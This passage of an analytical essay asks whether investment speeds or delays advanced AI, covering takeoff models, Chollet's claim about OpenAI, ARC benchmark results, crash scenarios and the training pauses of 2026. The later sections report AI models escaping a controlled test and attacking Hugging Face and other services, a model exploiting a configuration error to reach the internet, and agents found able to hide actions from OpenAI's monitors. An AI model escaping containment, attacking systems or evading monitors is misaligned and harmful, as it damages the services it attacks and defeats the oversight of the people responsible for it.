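The threshold is fixed, so if more of the progress towards it has come from spending, less has come from better software and hardware. More of the software pool is then left when the takeoff begins. Software is the largest pool in the model, and AI researchers can use it up fastest, so the takeoff is faster. In one of the post's tests, pre-takeoff spending used up its pool three times as fast, and the maximum speed rose from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year.

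Adding a second effect made the difference much larger. A bigger training budget buys a bigger computer, which can run more AI researchers once training ends. In the model, a hundredfold rise in spending allows ten times as many AI researchers, who use up the software pool about three times as fast. With this effect, the same change in early spending raised the maximum speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year.

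The author warns that these numbers are only illustrations. One arbitrary choice makes the pools run down 100 times faster once the takeoff begins, before adjusting for delays. The author chose other values to make the takeoff start around 2040 and to balance the effect of having more AI researchers. Raising investment in Davidson's model produced a similar trend, but the author didn't consider this enough to confirm the result.

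The model contradicts Altman's claim that starting sooner leads to a slower takeoff, at least when the early start comes from higher spending. Spending on better software does slow the takeoff in the model, because it uses up improvements that would otherwise drive it. A pause that mainly stopped software research would make the takeoff faster, because it would leave those improvements for later.

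The effect on dates depends on when the takeoff would otherwise have begun. If it is so far off that spending would have reached its limit by then anyway, and research on hardware and software stays the same, extra early spending changes neither the start of the takeoff nor its speed, so no time is gained. If the takeoff is close, extra spending makes it begin sooner and go faster. Both effects bring the later milestones forward, and R is positive.

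A faster takeoff can't make up for a long software pause. Covering ten factors of ten takes five months at 24 factors of ten a year, and a little over two months at 52. If a pause raised the speed from 24 to 52, the faster takeoff would recover less than three months of the delay.

A commenter on the post objected to treating the spending pool as fixed, because the most that anyone could spend on a training run grows as the world makes more AI chips. The commenter estimated that this limit doubles every couple of years and concluded that one advantage of spending more now is that the pool has less time to grow. But AI spending itself causes some of that growth, so a company that spends more now may also enlarge the pool.

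## Ways that investment could delay AI

Investment delays AI only if it leaves the field worse off than if nobody had spent the money. This could happen if researchers stop sharing their results or crowd into an approach that leads nowhere. It could also happen if investors lose their money and stay away for years, or if a serious incident leads governments to stop the work. If the investment only brings the easy discoveries forward, the lead it creates can disappear, but AI can't arrive later than it would have without the investment.

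### Chollet's claim about OpenAI

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, claimed in Patel's June 2024 podcast interview *Francois Chollet* that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". Afifi-Sabet repeated the claim in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

Chollet gave two reasons. He blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of leading research, which he said had been normal four years earlier. He also thought OpenAI's success had started a rush into language models that took money and people away from everything else.

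He regards language models as an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. In his view, they mostly retrieve and reapply stored patterns, so larger models are more useful but no better at dealing with something truly new. He wanted more work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves a given problem, with a neural network suggesting where to look.

As long as a field doesn't lose knowledge, it can fall behind the baseline by at most one day per day. If the change began in 2020, OpenAI could have delayed the field by at most four years by the time of the interview, and only if nobody had made any progress towards AGI since 2020. The rest of Chollet's 5 to 10 years of delay would have to come later.

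The claim therefore depends partly on when AGI arrives. If AGI as Chollet defines it arrives in 2028, a ten-year setback would mean the field would otherwise have had it in 2018, before the change he complains about. A five-year setback would mean the field would otherwise have had it in 2023.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows research because laboratories repeat each other's experiments and can't build on each other's results. Chollet said that the big laboratories had tried his benchmark, done badly and published nothing, which leaves others to repeat the same failures. Mike Knoop, who launched a prize for the benchmark with him, complained in the same interview that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 contained no technical detail and that Google's paper on Gemini gave none about the model's ability to handle long texts. He pointed out that open research had produced the transformer design behind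 both models.

OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, illustrates the problem. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet could only speculate about how the model worked. He thought it searched through possible chains of reasoning, and noted that Demis Hassabis had hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was researching this idea. If Chollet was right, two laboratories may have spent over a year developing the same method separately.

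But wasted research wouldn't easily delay AI by five years. Suppose secrecy permanently wastes half of all AI research. In the model of compute and algorithms, with compute growing fivefold a year, milestones would eventually arrive about 11 weeks late, because growing compute soon makes up for the lost experiments. To cause a five-year delay, secrecy would have to make research more than 10 million times less productive.

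Secrets also don't last long. DeepSeek caught up with o1 within months, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some secrecy would probably have come without OpenAI, since any company has a reason to hide a method that could earn it billions.

The calculation treats discoveries as interchangeable, which may be wrong. If AGI requires one particular idea, and the only person likely to have it never sees the result that would have suggested it, the delay could be much longer than 11 weeks. In that case, Chollet's argument depends less on secrecy than on whether the field is pursuing the right approaches.

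### Whether language models crowded out a better approach

Concentrating on language models would delay AGI only if AGI needs an idea from outside that work, the people who would have found the idea have moved into language models instead, and the investment does not help anyone else find it.

Chollet's own figures make the second condition doubtful. He said that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, but that progress was faster because they explored more directions. If the field has grown a thousandfold and 99% of it now works on language models, the remaining 1% is still ten times as large as the whole field was then, so the number of people working on other approaches may not have fallen. However, the people who switched to language models may have been unusually good, and those who stayed may struggle to get compute.

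His benchmark, ARC, gives some evidence on the other two conditions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and Chollet designed them so that memorised answers would help little. He told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year.

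Six months later, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize couldn't tell how much this had helped because it had not tested a version without that training. Chollet still called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

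He also thought the result supported his case against relying on scale. He argued that nobody could have reached these scores by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that further progress would need new ideas. He believed o3 worked in a way close to the combination he had recommended, in which a neural network guides a search for programs. One difference was that o3's "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which a computer could not run to check the answer, so another model had to judge them.

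So Chollet may have been right that language models lacked something important, but within months a company that had concentrated on them supplied at least part of it, with a new method that was itself built on a language model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the investment led away from AGI, because the investment paid for both the language model and the research that found the new method.

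Later versions of the benchmark followed a similar course. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, o3 at first scored only 1–2% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a system can combine ideas in new ways. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. On the standard version of this test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026.

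Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own software to keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models took the test under different conditions. Under comparable conditions Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

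Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so the number of moves matters more to his argument than the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's software, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer moves than AI. Astra also invented a shorthand for the rules of each game and used it to plan, which looks much like the ability Chollet had said language models lacked.

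ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world, and an approach that does well on them could still fail elsewhere. Some other approach might also have got this far sooner with the same money. But for Chollet's claim to be true, that approach would have had to save 5 to 10 years, and the results since 2024 have made that less likely.

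### What survives a financial crash

Investment could also delay AI by ending in a crash. If laboratories spend far more than they can earn, investors may lose so much that they refuse to fund even sensible projects for years afterwards.

AI research has lost funding before, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report criticizing AI research for Britain's Science Research Council, and support for AI at British universities shrank. American military funding also fell in the 1970s. In the late 1980s, companies lost interest in expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists), and the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed.

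The knowledge survived, and a small number of researchers kept working on backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, when these networks were unfashionable. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised the method in 1986. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students used it on two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, the image classifier that started the modern boom.

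Those researchers could rely on cheaper chips because demand from gaming, offices and the internet had funded chip development while AI was out of favour. But AI companies now buy most of the most advanced chips, so a crash in AI would also slow the improvement of its hardware.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a closer match in this respect. Companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre and overestimated how quickly demand would grow. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom followed in July. Shareholders and lenders lost enormous sums, and many engineers lost their jobs, but the fibre stayed in the ground. New owners bought networks for a fraction of what they cost to build, and internet companies later had plenty of cheap capacity.

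Data centres would also remain if their owners went out of business. Their buildings and power connections could stay useful for decades, but the chips would lose value much sooner. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a six-year-old chip provides an eighth of what the same money would buy today. A short crash might therefore make computing power cheaper for the remaining researchers, but a six-year crash would leave them with mostly outdated chips.

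Secrecy could make a crash more damaging, because a bankrupt laboratory's best methods might exist only in its private files and in the memories of staff who had moved to other work. The researchers who revived neural networks were able to read the old papers.

A crash doesn't necessarily delay AI, because the field enters it with more compute than it would have had without the boom. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year during the boom and then stays completely flat during the crash, while in the baseline it grows steadily at a slower rate. After the crash, both fields grow at the slower rate. The table shows how long the flat period can last before the baseline catches up:

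| Growth of compute in the baseline | After a 4-year boom | After an 8-year boom |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 8 months | 15 months |
| Threefold a year | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Twofold a year | 5.3 years | 10.6 years |

If the boom began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and ended now, a two-year freeze would slightly delay later milestones, assuming compute would have grown threefold a year without the boom. If compute would have grown only twofold a year, the field would still be well ahead after the freeze. Milestones reached during the boom would have come early in either case.

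A complete freeze in the stock of AI chips would also be worse than what most crashes would cause. If the stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, the last year's purchases make up about 70% of it. If companies then halved their spending while chips kept improving at their usual rate, the stock would still grow by about half the next year. Companies would have to stop buying chips almost completely for the stock to stay flat.

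There are signs that investors could pull back. OpenAI expects its revenue to cover less than half of its spending in 2026, so it would have to make deep cuts if it couldn't raise outside money. This shortfall makes the company vulnerable to a crash but doesn't show how likely one is. Google and Microsoft could keep buying chips if OpenAI failed, because they have profits from other businesses.

A crash could therefore outweigh the gain from the boom, but only if it was both deep and long, or if the boom had added little. The risk is largest for milestones many years away. A crash in 2027 might hardly affect a milestone due in 2028, since laboratories would already have most of the data centres they needed.

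### The training pauses of 2026

AI incidents have already stopped some capabilities work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

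In September, a model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted training and internal use of these models on 1 October.

The table lists the main interruptions:

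| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, less than seven weeks after the attack |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI abandoned the planned release |

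Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra to safety concerns. Shelving a product costs a laboratory revenue and keeps outsiders from learning from it. Shelving delays research less, because the laboratory can still use the unreleased model for its own work if it considers that safe.

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. If the company does a fifth of the field's research and had stopped all of it on those days, the field would have lost about five days of work. It lost less because smaller training runs continued in August and OpenAI spent part of the September pause improving its security. Such a loss also shrinks over time, as a one-off lead in algorithms does. If compute grows fivefold a year and λ is 0.5, a five-day loss shrinks to about two days after a year.

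Even Christiano's lower estimate was that ChatGPT sped up the field by one to four weeks, so one successful product probably sped it up by more than both of OpenAI's pauses delayed it.

The new security measures may delay OpenAI's research more than the pauses did. OpenAI says that meeting its higher standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the September incident, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access and intends to continue until it has better safeguards.

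If measures like these permanently took up 5% of the whole field's compute, milestones would arrive about 12 days late, or about seven weeks late at 20%. Unlike the delay from a pause, this delay wouldn't fade while the measures stayed in place. More measures may also be necessary. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

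### Governments and the pressure to continue

The incidents have made AI safety a mainstream political topic. Live Science reports that AI executives have jointly called for slower research. Others have made the same appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but neither appeal stops any training by itself.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down, and the laboratories feel pressure to continue. In August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar developments outside the company (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A laboratory that expects its rivals to catch up has a reason to keep its pauses short.

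Local restrictions could delay AI even if national governments do nothing. Texas, for example, has paused approvals for data centres. Suppose a state that would have hosted a tenth of the world's new AI chips stopped every project for a year, and nobody built elsewhere instead. The world would end the year with about 7% fewer AI chips, a delay of about three weeks if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year. In practice, companies would move many of the projects to other states or countries. The effect would also come late, because data centres take a long time to build.

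### How a longer halt could change the total

The short pauses of 2026 are weak evidence that later ones will be short. Only about three and a half months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and late October. If halts of a year or more began at random, once a year on average, there would be a 75% chance that none began in that time. If they began once every five years on average, the chance would be 94%, so this record is barely enough to distinguish between the two rates.

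The rate may also change. Companies can stop a training run within hours, but legislators usually take months or years to pass a law. More capable models could cause much worse incidents than those of 2026, and a government that tolerated an attack on a few computer systems might ban further training if people died.

Even a long ban wouldn't necessarily mean that investment had delayed AI. Suppose that the field will have a serious accident whenever it reaches a certain level of capability, and that governments will then stop all work for two years. Investment that gets the field there a month sooner brings the accident, the ban and the end of the ban forward by a month, so AI still arrives a month early. If the ban instead ended on a fixed date, such as after an election, AI would arrive when it would have without the investment.

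Investment delays advanced AI overall only if it causes a ban that would otherwise not have happened, or makes one last longer. This is possible because safeguards take time to develop. With a slower build-up, laboratories might have secured their training systems before their models could break out of them. A large, fast-growing industry may also frighten voters more than a small one with the same technology.

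We can calculate how much an investment would have to increase the probability of a halt to cancel its own gain on average. The table assumes that the field makes no progress during the halt and doesn't catch up afterwards:

| Time gained by the investment | One-year halt | Five-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 6 percentage points | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 12 weeks | 23 points | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
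| 2 years | Impossible | 40 points | 20 points |

In the first row, a permanent 10% rise in the field's compute brings AI forward by 22 days. If that rise also made a ten-year halt just 0.6 percentage points more likely, the average time gained would be zero, although the investment would still bring AI forward in nearly every case. Nobody can measure such a small change in political risk, so it is hard to rule out. But it would be a large effect for one investment, since ten similar investments that each added as much would make a halt about six points more likely.

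The same reasoning gives less support for a delay when applied to the whole industry. Years of growing investment have probably brought advanced AI forward by years rather than weeks, and a halt would have to last at least as long to cancel that gain. OpenAI's longest complete stop in training its most capable models lasted 11 days.
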